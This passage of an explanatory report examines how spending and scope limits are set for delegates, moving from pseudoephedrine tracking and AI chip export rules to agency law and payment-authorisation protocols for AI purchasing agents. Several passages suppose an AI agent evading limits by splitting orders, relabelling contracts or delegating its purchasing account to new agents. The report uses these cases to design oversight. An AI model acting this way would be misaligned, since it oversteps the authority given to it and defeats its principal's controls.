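The limit applied to each person's total purchases from the start, but a shop with a paper logbook could see only its own sales, so a customer could buy the full amount at one pharmacy and then buy more at the next. Some states then required shops to report sales to a shared electronic system. The most common one, which linked 17 states by late 2012, checks each sale against the customer's purchases in all of them and sends the shop an alert to refuse any sale that would exceed the limit. In 2011, when 11 states used it, it blocked about 435,000 purchases, or 2.7% of those attempted. Some of these were blocked because the customer was under age or had a relevant conviction, rather than because of the limit.

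When tracking made it harder for one person to buy from many shops, drug makers recruited friends, students, homeless people and others to buy the legal amount each, then pooled the purchases. Police call this "smurfing". A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, which left plenty to pay the recruits.

Other buyers used false identities. Tennessee police found that a ring of at least eight people had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months to buy more than 664 grams. The tracking system blocked only one of their transactions, for 2.4 grams. Eight people using their real names could have bought 648 grams over the same period without exceeding the limit, so the false IDs may have added little to the amount. They probably helped more by hiding the buying pattern, since eight customers who bought the maximum every month would have been easy to notice.

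Police seizures of methamphetamine labs and related sites did not fall in the states that adopted tracking. In Kentucky, which began tracking in June 2008, seizures rose from 310 in 2007 to 1,758 in 2011. Nationally, they fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, as sales restrictions spread, then rose above 15,000 in 2010.

Tracking may have helped despite these numbers, since seizures might have risen even more without it. Around 2007, users learned to make the drug in a single plastic bottle with less pseudoephedrine than before. Small labs multiplied, and each bottle counts as one lab, just as a large operation does. A fixed quantity limit can also weaken as production methods change. If a gram of pseudoephedrine makes more batches than it did when Congress set the limit at 9 grams a month, the same limit allows more harm.

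Blocking sales also made investigators' work harder. Police in Indiana and Tennessee had previously used systems that recorded purchases above the limit without preventing them, and such a purchase could justify a search warrant. Once the software refused those sales, people stopped at the limit and no longer stood out. A hard cap on an agent is likely to have a similar effect, so a principal that reviews only refused orders would miss agents that repeatedly stop just short of the cap.

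Oregon and Mississippi instead required a prescription for every purchase of pseudoephedrine. There is no set limit on how much a doctor may prescribe, so these states in effect replaced a quantity limit with an approval threshold of zero. Meth lab seizures fell afterwards, and the GAO concluded that the prescription rule appears to have contributed. The GAO could not estimate the overall cost to patients with colds, who might have to pay for a medical visit.

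### Computing power as a unit

The United States has had to change both what it counts and whose total it counts when limiting AI chip exports. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, introduced limits to keep the most powerful chips out of China. BIS assessed each chip by its processing performance and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, developed the A800 and H800 to comply with these limits, according to Export Compliance Daily.

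A limit per chip has the same weakness as a limit per order. A buyer can replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones, which the law firm Baker McKenzie gives as the reason for changes that BIS made in 2023. BIS dropped the data-exchange measure and added "performance density", which is roughly a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip falls into the most restricted group if it has either:

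- a total processing performance of at least 4,800; or
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

A chip with a performance of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a performance density of 6. If a designer cuts it into three equal chips, each has a performance of 1,600 and an area of about 267 square millimetres, but the density of each is still 6, so all three remain restricted. This makes a density limit unusual, because it is harder to evade by splitting even when nobody keeps a running total.

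The protection doesn't cover chips with a performance below 1,600. If the designer makes four chips instead, each has a performance of 1,200 and none is restricted. The buyer then has to connect and power more chips to do the same work, so the rule makes splitting more expensive but still possible. A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same performance over more silicon. A chip with a performance of 1,600 leaves the most restricted group if it is larger than about 270 square millimetres.

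BIS anticipated this by creating a second group for chips just below the limits. A chip with a performance of 1,600 stays in that group until its area exceeds 500 square millimetres. Under the 2023 rules, an exporter had to notify BIS before sending such chips to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, the density threshold was meant to "preempt future workarounds".

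The 2023 rules also began requiring a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. A requirement based only on destination would have let a Chinese company buy through a subsidiary elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement was still in force. Opening another subsidiary therefore does not free a company from the restriction, whereas a false ID gave the Tennessee ring a new purchase limit.

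In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export some powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States and checks on who will use the chips remotely. Chips imported for that testing would presumably face a 25% tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

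Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in other countries. In the terms used for purchases, this is restructuring, because the customer can use the chips although none are exported to it. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by counting the computing power a data centre supplies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

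According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals 2,500 chips with a performance of 4,800 each. The requirement also applies if someone who already has the chips transfers them or changes their use in a way that takes the data centre over the threshold.

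The threshold covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones that share resources and operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a service between two buildings on the same network. A customer might still rent just under 12 million units from each of several unrelated operators, none of which knows about the others, much as Waldemar Ratzlaf bought cashier's checks from several banks. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers, but a customer's ownership does not show how much it rents elsewhere. The rule is weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how customers will respond.

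### Choosing the unit

A quantity limit works only if the delegate cannot change how much counts as one unit. Suppose the company limits its agent to 20 units per order and a supplier sells sensors in kits of 12. If the gate counts each kit as one unit, the agent can order 240 sensors. The pseudoephedrine law avoids this by counting grams. According to GAO figures for 2011, boxes held an average of 1.9 grams in completed sales and 2.4 grams in blocked sales. A limit on boxes would have counted large and small boxes the same and encouraged people to buy the larger ones.

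Even a technical unit can be ambiguous. Companies told BIS that there were several ways to calculate the performance figure in the 2022 chip rules. BIS replaced that figure with total processing performance and specified how to calculate it. An ambiguous unit lets the delegate pick the calculation that gives the lowest number, and leaves honest exporters unsure whether they need a licence.

A quantity limit works better when the count comes from a source other than the delegate. A purchasing agent might describe an order for many devices as "one monitoring system", but the company's network keeps a list of connected devices. If the manager cares about the number of devices, the gate should count those on the list plus those on order.

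Quantities of different goods also can't sensibly be added together, because sensors are counted in pieces, software in user accounts and consultants in days. If the company sets a separate limit of 20 for each of ten types of device, the agent can connect 200 devices without approval. A single limit on connected devices would prevent this, but it would not cover consultants. Money is the only measure that covers everything the agent buys, so the company has good reason to keep the $10,000 gate alongside any quantity limits.

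The hardest problem with quantity limits is that they count every unit equally. Emailing 100,000 customers about new opening hours does less harm than emailing one patient's medical record to the wrong person. A limit of 10,000 recipients would hold the announcement for approval but let the medical record through. A limit low enough to catch the medical record would require a manager to approve every email.

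A principal can sometimes weight the units it counts. Total processing performance, for example, gives a powerful chip more weight than a weak one. But the weights cover only what the designer of the limit thought to measure. The same computing power can train a military AI system or recommend shoes to online shoppers, and BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems from the November rule because they do not pose the same threat. To distinguish these uses, BIS had to ask what the customer would do with the chips.

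## Scope limits

A scope limit is a rule about the kind of commitment a delegate may make, whatever its price or size. A principal can consider what a purchase is for, as BIS does with chips. AdCP, for example, requires human review of housing, lending, employment and pharmaceutical advertising. A principal could also forbid a purchasing agent from ever promising to buy sensors from a single supplier.

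Some organisations limit a delegate's signing authority only by the kind of contract. According to the University System of New Hampshire's *Contracting*, the treasurer authorises two officials to sign research contracts with "no dollar limits". Others also limit the amount. The form in the University of Rochester's *Sample Delegation Document* (2020) has blanks for the types of contract, the maximum total expenditure and an optional expiry date. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Contract Review and Approval and Signatory Authority Policy*, a sample for companies, sets signing authority by contract type, duration and amount.

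### What published schedules restrict

Three published schedules show what organisations restrict apart from money. The University of Rochester's *Policy on Contracts, Signatures, and Financial Authority* lists contracts that the university's lawyers must review before anyone signs, because of their terms or their subject. The University of Texas System's *Delegation to Act on Behalf of the Board* lists the matters that the governing board delegates and those it keeps, and the board keeps any matter that appears on both lists. The *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) from HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, sets out when government departments need Treasury approval and which spending they must refer to the Treasury "irrespective of size".

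| What the limit looks at | Published trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Lobbying or political events" | University of Rochester |
| Counterparty | Most contracts with a foreign government, "regardless of dollar amount" | University of Texas System |
| Category of goods or services | Construction, clinical trials, information technology with negotiated terms | University of Rochester |
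| Duration | Terms that "commit the University for three or more years" | University of Rochester |
| Exclusivity | None by name | |
| Guarantees and indemnities | "guarantees, indemnities or letters of comfort creating contingent liabilities" | HM Treasury |
| Intellectual property | "technology or copyright or trademark licenses" | University of Rochester |
| Reversibility | Unusual transactions, such as those "imposing lasting commitments" | HM Treasury |
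| Power to delegate further | "A secondary delegate may not further delegate authority to any other individual" | University of Texas System |

These triggers can override a high money limit. A dean at Rochester may sign contracts up to $1 million, but not one that could create unusual liability, such as a promise to cover the other party for its own negligence. Even for a $500 contract containing that promise, the university has to consult its president and its lawyers before anyone signs. The Texas board reserves approval of all contracts with the system's senior officers, where the price is a poor measure of the conflict of interest.

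A limit on a contract's duration works best when it also accounts for whether the contract can be ended early. At the University of Rochester, a three-year term doesn't by itself require legal review if the university can end the contract earlier for convenience and without penalty. A limit based only on duration would treat a 60-month lease that a company can leave at any time the same as one that binds it for the full term.

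Limits on further delegation matter especially for AI agents, because an agent can pass on its authority by starting a second agent and giving it the company's purchasing account. Rochester lets a delegate pass on authority only with written approval from the original delegator, and any delegation takes effect only once the lawyers have a copy. A company could likewise keep a register of agents and have its purchasing system reject orders from any agent not on it.

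Exclusivity is missing from all these lists. The closest triggers are "commercially unusual" terms at Rochester and "non-standard contractual terms" at the Treasury. Rights in data are also hard to find, although Rochester reviews terms that would stop its academics from publishing research. A company that copied one of these schedules for a purchasing agent would have to add exclusivity and data rights.

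### Why dividing the price does not help

A delegate can divide a price into smaller ones, but cannot do the same to a promise of exclusivity. Let *s* be 1 for an order that contains a forbidden term and 0 for one that does not. If the delegate divides a commitment into *n* orders, the gate triggers when

max(*s*₁, … *s*ₙ) = 1

A delegate can't avoid a scope limit on exclusivity by splitting an order or lowering its price, because at least one of the orders has to contain the promise of exclusivity. A scope limit can also catch commitments that add $0 to a running total, such as a free guarantee of another firm's debt, and it could hold back an email that discloses a single patient's medical record.

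This argument covers only features that appear within a single order. Three one-year contracts, signed back to back, can keep a company with the same supplier for three years without any of them reaching a three-year trigger. Dividing a purchase can also hide its purpose. If a company forbids its agent to buy equipment for monitoring staff, the agent could order cameras, storage and face-recognition software separately, and each would have an innocent use. The principal has to look at related purchases together to see their duration or purpose, just as it does to see their total price.

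### Vague categories and convenient labels

Reviewers may disagree about whether a contract is unusual. The Treasury never lets departments approve "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending themselves. Spending is repercussive if it may set a precedent or create costs elsewhere in government. Novelty, according to the guidance, is "subjective to the organisation undertaking the spending". For instance, buying military equipment is routine for the Ministry of Defence but would be novel for the Department for Transport.

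To deal with this vagueness, the Treasury lists examples that always count, advises departments to ask when a dispute is likely, and makes each department's most senior official personally responsible for the decision. Auditors can later disagree with that official. A company can use the first two methods with an AI agent by giving it worked examples and telling it to refer doubtful cases, but personal responsibility will not make the agent careful.

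A delegate can also avoid a scope limit by describing a contract as a type it may approve. The Texas board delegates contracts for "routinely purchased supplies or equipment", a category with no money limit of its own. An official who described a new sensor network as routine equipment might avoid needing the board's approval. The board would still have to approve the purchase if the seller were a foreign government, because the list of reserved matters overrides the delegation.

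One remedy is to define categories by what a document does. Rochester's policy treats a letter or memorandum as a contract if it describes an obligation to pay money or "to do or not do something". That wording would cover a promise not to buy from anyone else. A delegate may still find a term with nearly the same effect, such as a promise to buy 95% of the company's sensors from one supplier, or a rebate that the company must repay if it buys elsewhere. A better rule would cover any term that forbids or penalises buying from others. Someone other than the delegate should apply it to the full contract, because a delegate's summary may leave the term out.

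Broad categories catch more of these terms but also send more harmless contracts for higher review. The University of Louisville's *University Contract Review and Approval and Signature Authority* requires lawyers to review all contracts, whatever their amount, apart from exceptions the lawyers set. An AI agent that accepts terms dozens of times a day would soon give those lawyers more contracts than they could review.

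According to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025), a central digital team in the British government received about 2,400 spending cases between January and October 2025 and approved 79% of them without conditions. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had to approve contractors and temporary staff paid more than £1,000 a day. In 2024 it received 246 requests and approved them all, though it asked for more information about some.

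The reviews may still have been useful despite these figures, because departments may have dropped weak requests knowing that someone would examine them. The office was also arguing for fewer controls, so it had reason to choose striking examples. But a reviewer who refuses nothing in a year saves money only by discouraging bad requests. A company could test for this effect by sending a random sample of such requests to the reviewer and allowing the rest, without telling the delegates which ones it will sample.

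### Lists of the allowed and the forbidden

A principal can write a scope limit as a list of forbidden kinds of commitment or a list of allowed kinds. If a delegate wants to make a kind of commitment the principal didn't foresee, it can go ahead under a list of forbidden kinds, but must refer the commitment to a person for approval under a list of allowed kinds.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 commitments a month: 950 are familiar and harmless, 10 contain terms the company knows it wants to stop, and 40 are of kinds nobody considered. A manager would review 10 of them if the company lists what is forbidden, or 50 if it lists what is allowed. At $50 a review, the list of what is allowed costs an extra $2,000 a month, which is worthwhile if the 40 extra reviews prevent more than that in harm on average. Avoiding one five-year renewal of the $800-a-month sensor trial would save $48,000, enough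 to pay for two years of these extra reviews.

The calculation depends on the first group being large. If the company's list of allowed commitments covered only 500 of the 950 harmless ones, the manager would have to review 500 commitments a month and might start approving them unread. A list of allowed commitments therefore suits an agent that buys the same few things repeatedly much better than one that explores new markets.

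Britain's Treasury used to set separate, lower money limits for unusual kinds of spending. Its *Delegated Authority Guidance*, updated in August 2026, replaces many of these limits with criteria for what departments can approve themselves. If a payment meets all the criteria, the department's ordinary limits apply. If it fails any of them, the department must get the Treasury's approval before making a commitment. For example, the guidance lists cases in which departments may pay in advance, such as for software subscriptions or for training courses they can't book any other way. All other advance payments need Treasury approval.

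The new criteria often require evidence from someone other than the person who wants to spend. Unless a department has already accepted liability, it can approve compensation itself only if legal advice puts its chance of successfully contesting the claim at 50% or less. The advice must also confirm that the payment does not exceed the most likely award in court. A delegate would find it harder to make a payment meet these criteria than to call it "routine". The Treasury still keeps a £3 million limit for guarantees and indemnities outside a department's normal business. The limit presumably applies to the amount the department might have to pay, which is a better measure than the price. A free guarantee of a $48,000 debt would then count as $48,000.

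A list of permitted actions also needs regular additions, or the same kinds of harmless contracts will keep going to someone more senior for approval. Under the University of North Texas System's *Legal Review of Contracts*, the System's lawyers publish new criteria every year for contracts that can skip individual review. The Treasury has a faster method for payments that fall just outside the rules of a benefit or other scheme. It must normally approve the first payment of each type, but the department can then make others "strictly consistent" with that precedent if it notifies the Treasury immediately.

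An AI agent could follow the same procedure with software licences. A manager would review a supplier's terms once, and the agent could accept them again as long as the text was identical. If the supplier changed a sentence, the licence would go back to the manager. A program can compare two texts exactly, so the agent would not have to judge whether the new terms resemble the old ones.

The agent could also use both kinds of list, accepting anything on the allowed list, refusing anything on the forbidden list and referring everything else. If a contract fits both lists, the forbidden list should prevail, as it does in Texas. Otherwise, a supplier could add an exclusivity clause to an order for routine supplies and the agent would accept it.

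### A cheaper quote from another supplier

Suppose a manager approves 60 sensors from a named supplier for $48,000, and the agent then finds the same sensors elsewhere for $43,000. The new price is within every money limit, but *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, argues that an approval naming the supplier doesn't cover a cheaper quote from a different seller.

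Whether the agent should have to ask again depends on why the approval named the supplier. If the manager copied the name from the first quote, the change does no harm and saves $5,000. If the manager named the supplier because the company had checked its security or its treatment of customer data, the new seller has not passed that check. The agent can't tell from the name alone which case applies, so an approval should state which terms are fixed and which may change.

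A list of approved suppliers can settle many of these cases in advance. At Rochester, suppliers must complete a qualification process before anyone presents their contracts for signature. If a company did the same, its agent could switch between qualified suppliers and refer quotes from any others to a manager. A $50 review is cheap compared with a $5,000 saving. If the quote expires before the manager replies, the company loses the saving but can still buy from the first supplier.

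### A free trial with an exclusivity clause

The free sensor trial is harder because it looks too small to need a contract review. Rochester exempts non-negotiable, single-user "click through" licences from its review of information technology contracts. This saves its lawyers from reading every app's terms, but it could also let through a free trial with an exclusivity clause. A lawyer might argue that the clause still needs review as a "commercially unusual" term, but an employee who clicks "accept" is unlikely to consider this.

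The University of Toledo's *Contract review and approval process* covers contracts of any value, "including no dollar value". Only people with signing authority may click to accept a contract, and free software must go through the university's purchasing procedures. These rules would cover the trial, but also every harmless free program. The Treasury takes a narrower approach, in which departments may need its consent for agreements that set no minimum spending but bind the government to conditions or other terms.

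For a purchasing agent, the narrower approach is more practical. Software can search the terms of every free offer for a short list of restrictions, such as exclusivity, automatic renewal, indemnities and rights over the company's data. A manager then needs to review only the offers that contain one of these restrictions or that the software can't interpret. The Texas board also presumes that a contract without a stated value exceeds its threshold if it lasts more than four years. Under that rule, a five-year exclusivity promise would need approval but a three-year one would not.

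### An amendment after approval

A contract can also change after it has passed the approval check. In Texas, if the board has not approved a contract, any amendment that takes the total above the threshold must go to the board. If the board has approved it, an amendment needs new approval only when it is worth more than 25% of the approved contract.

The 25% allowance lets minor changes go ahead without board approval, but the rule appears to test each amendment separately. If a company applied it to an approved $48,000 sensor contract, its agent could add $12,000 at a time without approval, and five such amendments would bring the contract to $108,000. If the rule instead counted the total of all amendments since the last approval, the second amendment would need approval.

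The Treasury applies its limits to a project's whole cost. If a project grows beyond a department's limit after approval, the department must obtain consent for the money it has already spent as well as the money it still plans to spend. The reviewer then sees the full cost, but stopping the project at that point may waste what the department has spent.

A percentage rule also misses amendments that don't change the price, such as extending a notice period from one month to two years or adding an indemnity. Rochester's policy applies equally to amendments and to terminations, which can also be costly if the university gives up a warranty, for example. A gate should check the complete contract as amended and apply every limit as if the contract were new.

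### When an unauthorised contract still binds

All these limits are instructions from a principal to its delegate. The seller may know nothing about them, so breaking one does not necessarily undo the contract.

The law of agency distinguishes what a principal has actually allowed from what it appears to have allowed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on the subject, uses "agent" for a person who acts for a principal, such as an employee. An agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to act as they do.

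A vague limit may fail to restrict an agent's actual authority. Under section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, an instruction has the meaning the agent knows the principal intends. If the agent doesn't know of an intended meaning, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the instruction. If a company tells an employee to avoid "unusual terms", and exclusivity clauses are common in the sensor trade, the employee may have actual authority to accept one. A rule that specifically mentions exclusivity makes it much harder to argue that the employee had this authority.

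Apparent authority exists when the seller reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did, according to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025). The agent's own assurances are not enough. *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, states that such authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". But the principal might create it by giving an employee the title of purchasing manager, or by paying for ten earlier orders without complaint.

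Suppose the company has privately forbidden that employee to accept exclusivity clauses. The contract can still bind the company if the seller does not know this and has good reason to think the employee can agree to one. According to Open Casebook's *Estoppel*, the company may also have to honour the contract if it knows the seller is mistaken about the employee's authority and takes no reasonable steps to correct the mistake.

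According to Singapore Law Watch, a legal information service, the law protects the seller because checking every buyer's internal permissions would make trade slow and expensive. It adds that an agent who exceeds their actual authority can be liable to the other party. Rochester's policy also states that employees may be personally liable, and that an unauthorised signature does not bind the university unless an officer later accepts the contract. A company could adopt the same rule on signatures, but a seller who had no reason to know of the policy could still rely on apparent authority.

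### Software that makes contracts

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent consents to act. That definition fits an employee much better than an AI agent. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, and it later published the law with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

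Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the actions that formed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing those actions. If they have not, the law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected or the person did not know about the individual transaction. The guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

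This could leave a company in a weaker position than if an employee had made the same mistake. When an employee exceeds their actual authority, the seller generally has to show apparent authority or another reason why the contract binds the company. But if the company's own software accepts a contract, the model law attributes the acceptance to the company, which then has to show why it isn't bound, for example under a rule on mistakes. The model law does not replace the law of agency or decide who is liable, however, so national courts could still treat an AI agent's limits differently.

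Article 8 prevents the seller from relying on an automated action if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the seller knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. Countries can leave this article out when they enact the model law.

Suppose an AI agent accepts five years of exclusivity in return for a free trial. The company would argue that nobody could expect such a bad bargain. The seller might reply that the company had foreseen this danger, since it wrote a rule against it. The test is what the company could reasonably have expected, so its private rule might even count against it. If the company kept the rule secret, it would also find it hard to meet the second condition, that the seller knew the company did not expect the result. The seller's case would be weaker if it had designed the offer to exploit careless software, because it could then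 hardly deny that knowledge.

Companies can settle more of this by agreement, including how to attribute automated actions, and they can replace Article 8 with their own rule for unexpected actions. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them.

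### Where the gate has to stand

A contract may bind the company as soon as its agent accepts an offer, so the approval check has to happen before the acceptance reaches the seller. A check on the invoice or the payment can stop money from leaving the account, but the company may still owe it. For a free trial, there may be no payment to check until the renewal.

An offer from the agent needs the same check as an acceptance, because the seller can turn it into a contract by agreeing. The Treasury goes further and requires departments to have a mandate before they negotiate a settlement or an investment, since talks can make a later refusal embarrassing. An AI purchasing agent can usually compare products and ask for prices without approval, but it should get approval before proposing exclusivity or a guarantee.

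The company can enforce this order by not giving the agent the power to sign. The agent prepares the complete contract, including any terms the contract refers to, and a separate program checks that text against the scope limits. Only the program can send the acceptance, and it sends exactly the text it checked. If a person has to decide, the program waits for their answer. The Treasury likewise requires written approval and does not let departments treat silence as consent.

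Approval after the event can't replace approval in advance. The Treasury sometimes approves spending retrospectively, if it would have agreed at the time and the department has taken steps to prevent a repeat. This can put the department's accounts in order, but a refusal would not by itself release the department from its contract with the supplier.

The company should also tell sellers about the agent's limits. A notice in the supplier agreement could state that the purchasing agent has no authority to accept exclusivity, guarantees or automatic renewal without a named officer's signature. A seller who has read the notice would find it hard to claim that it reasonably believed the agent had authority, or that it did not know such a term would be unexpected. The company then has to follow its own notice, because if it regularly honours contracts without the signature, sellers may reasonably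 conclude that it no longer requires one.

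## How spending authority is set for AI agents

If an agent cannot sign contracts or release money itself, another program has to store its limits and check each purchase against them. AdCP's governance agents do this for advertising. Developers have also published designs for payments in general. These designs differ in what they can measure and in who keeps the running total.

### Signed mandates in AP2

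Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for passwordless login. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent proves its authority with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has agreed to. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the "credential provider" that supplies the card or account details.

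A user who is present sees the finished order and signs mandates for it. If the user wants the agent to buy something later on its own, they sign an open mandate listing the conditions for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds an order that meets the conditions, it signs a closed mandate for that exact order and sends both mandates. The seller checks the order against the conditions before completing the sale, and the credential provider checks the payment before releasing anything the agent can pay with.

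AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. The screen where the user signs, and every check, therefore has to run on conventional software rather than a language model. An open mandate names the agent's cryptographic key, so another program that copies the mandate cannot use it. The mandate should expire as soon as the task allows. In a sample mandate, the agent has one hour to buy a pair of $199 trainers.

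The user can restrict an order by listing the allowed sellers, the acceptable items and the exact quantity of each. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the user set an amount range, a total budget, allowed payees and payment methods, a range of dates, and a limit on how often the agent can pay.

Suppose a manager signs an open mandate for the 60 warehouse sensors. Under AP2's quantity rule, the order has to match that quantity exactly, so the agent cannot buy 61 or place five orders of 12. The rule does not support spreading one mandate over several orders, and according to AP2's documentation, any extension allowing this would need a way to prevent duplicates. The rule prevents splitting, but it also means that if one supplier has 40 sensors and another has 20, the manager has to sign two mandates.

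The conditions work less well against commitments restructured to stay below a limit. The documentation's example of a repeated payment allows one payment a month, up to 12 times. Under that mandate, the agent could pay for the first year of the 60-month sensor lease but not the thirteenth month, when the company would still owe $38,400. None of the standard conditions covers contract length, automatic renewal or exclusivity. Anyone can define a new condition by giving it a name, a format and a method for checking it, but a company that adds one such as "no term over 12 months" gets no protection from it until its sellers' software can check it.

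If a seller or credential provider cannot determine whether a condition is met, AP2 also lets it return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order.

Checking a price requires only the mandate and the order, but checking a budget also requires a record of every earlier payment under the same mandate. Farigate, a small vendor of software that checks agents' actions, records AP2's budget and repeat-payment conditions as evidence but does not yet enforce them, so a payment that exceeds a signed $10,000 budget could pass Farigate's check. A company that relies on a budget has to find out which party in the chain adds up the payments. AP2 also had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026, according to the security survey *SoK*.

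### Running totals at a payment company

Dakota, a payments company, tracks agents' payments itself and lets customers cap both the amount and the number of payments within a set period, for each payee and for all payees together. Suppose the monthly caps were $10,000 per payee and $20,000 overall, and an agent tried to order 12 sensors from each of five suppliers, at $9,600 per order. Each payment would be within the payee's cap, but Dakota would refuse the third because it would bring the total to $28,800.

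Dakota's software checks a scheduled payment on the day it is due. Unless the agent looks up the remaining budget beforehand, nobody learns until that day that the payment will be refused, and the payee goes unpaid. The company may already owe the money by then, so it still needs a check on the order itself.

### Eight checks in a fixed order

Wang (2026), in *AESP*, describes a protocol for agents that pay with digital tokens on blockchains. Before signing a payment, the software checks:

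1. whether the amount is within the limit for one payment;
2. whether the time is within the permitted hours;
3. whether the recipient is on the approved list;
4. whether the blockchain is on the approved list;
5. whether the transaction method is on the approved list;
6. whether the agent has already made a payment under this policy, if the first one needs review;
7. whether enough money would remain in the account;
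8. whether the totals for the past 24 hours, the past seven days and the calendar month would stay within budget.

A payment that passes all eight checks goes ahead, and any other payment goes to the agent's owner. The budget check also sets the money aside. Because it comes last, a payment refused for another reason does not use up the budget.

An agent can have several policies, and a payment has to satisfy only one of them. If the ordinary policy allows $10,000 per payment and an emergency policy allows $50,000, the agent can buy all 60 sensors in one order even when there is no emergency. Wang acknowledges that the most permissive policy sets the limit, and leaves it to the owner to avoid issuing broad ones. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, instead requires a payment to satisfy every limit that applies. That is safer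 for a company where several managers write policies, because nobody can loosen a colleague's limit by accident.

Wang's protocol also keeps a separate total for each token, so a $10,000 budget for each of three tokens allows $30,000 in all. The same dollar-backed token on two blockchains counts as two tokens. An owner can keep the budgets from adding up by setting a limit for only one token, because payments in any other token then always go to the owner for approval.

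The sixth check applies only to the agent's first payment under the policy, not to its first payment to each recipient. Once the owner has approved a $20 payment to one supplier, the check no longer stops a first payment of $9,600 to another supplier on the list.

Wang has built the protocol as open-source software but has not yet measured how well it works. Wang hypothesises that the checks would block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5% of legitimate ones.

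### Rules that travel with the agent

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes that each agent come with a file of rules that both people and software can read. Each rule allows an action, denies it or escalates it to a person. The card also records which version of the rules is in force, and any exception needs a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

In the paper's banking example, the agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 (presumably pounds, since the example uses a British payment system) if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is low and the payee is not new. If a first payment to a new payee is 1,000 or more, the agent must refer it to a person. The agent may never pay anyone on a sanctions list.

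These published rules do not cover every payment. A payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee is too large for the first rule and, if nothing else about it is suspicious, matches neither of the others. A payment of 500 to a new payee can also fall outside all three rules. Mavračić presents the rules as a selection, so the full card may cover these cases. Such a card should end with a rule that sends every unmatched payment to a person. It also needs an order of precedence, because a payment made from an unexpected location can match both the rule that allows it and the rule that escalates it.

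The example card has a detector for more than three payments within an hour, but none of the detectors the paper lists adds up amounts. An agent could make three payments of 2,000 every hour, or 144,000 a day, without triggering the detector. A rule's condition can refer to other figures, so a company could add a daily total if its systems calculate and supply one. Mavračić allows either the agent itself or separate software to apply the rules. Separate software is the better choice for spending limits, because an agent that misreads its card would otherwise approve its own mistake.

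### What each design can measure

| Design | Price | Cumulative total | Quantity | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Range for each payment | Budget for repeated payments | Units of each item, number and frequency of payments | Items, sellers, payment methods, dates |
| Dakota | No single payment can exceed the cap on the total | Per payee and overall, within a set period | Number of payments, per payee and overall | Payees |
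| Wang's AESP | Maximum per payment for each token | Day, week and month for each token | None | Recipients, blockchains, methods, hours |
| Mavračić's Policy Cards | Maximum per payment | None in the banking example, but a rule could add one | Payments per hour | New payees, identity checks, sanctions |

All four designs can limit money and the choice of payee. Only AP2 also counts the goods, because it checks the order as well as the payment. A design that checks only payments cannot distinguish 12 sensors from one software licence at the same price. None of the standard measures would catch the free sensor trial with its exclusivity clause, so a company has to check the contract's text separately, whichever payment scheme it uses.

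### Two requests at the same moment

An agent can exceed a cumulative spending limit if software checks the running total and updates it in separate steps, because two purchases can each pass the check before either is recorded. Blackburn and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month with approved cloud-computing suppliers. Late in the month, it has $5,000 left when two $4,000 proposals arrive simultaneously.

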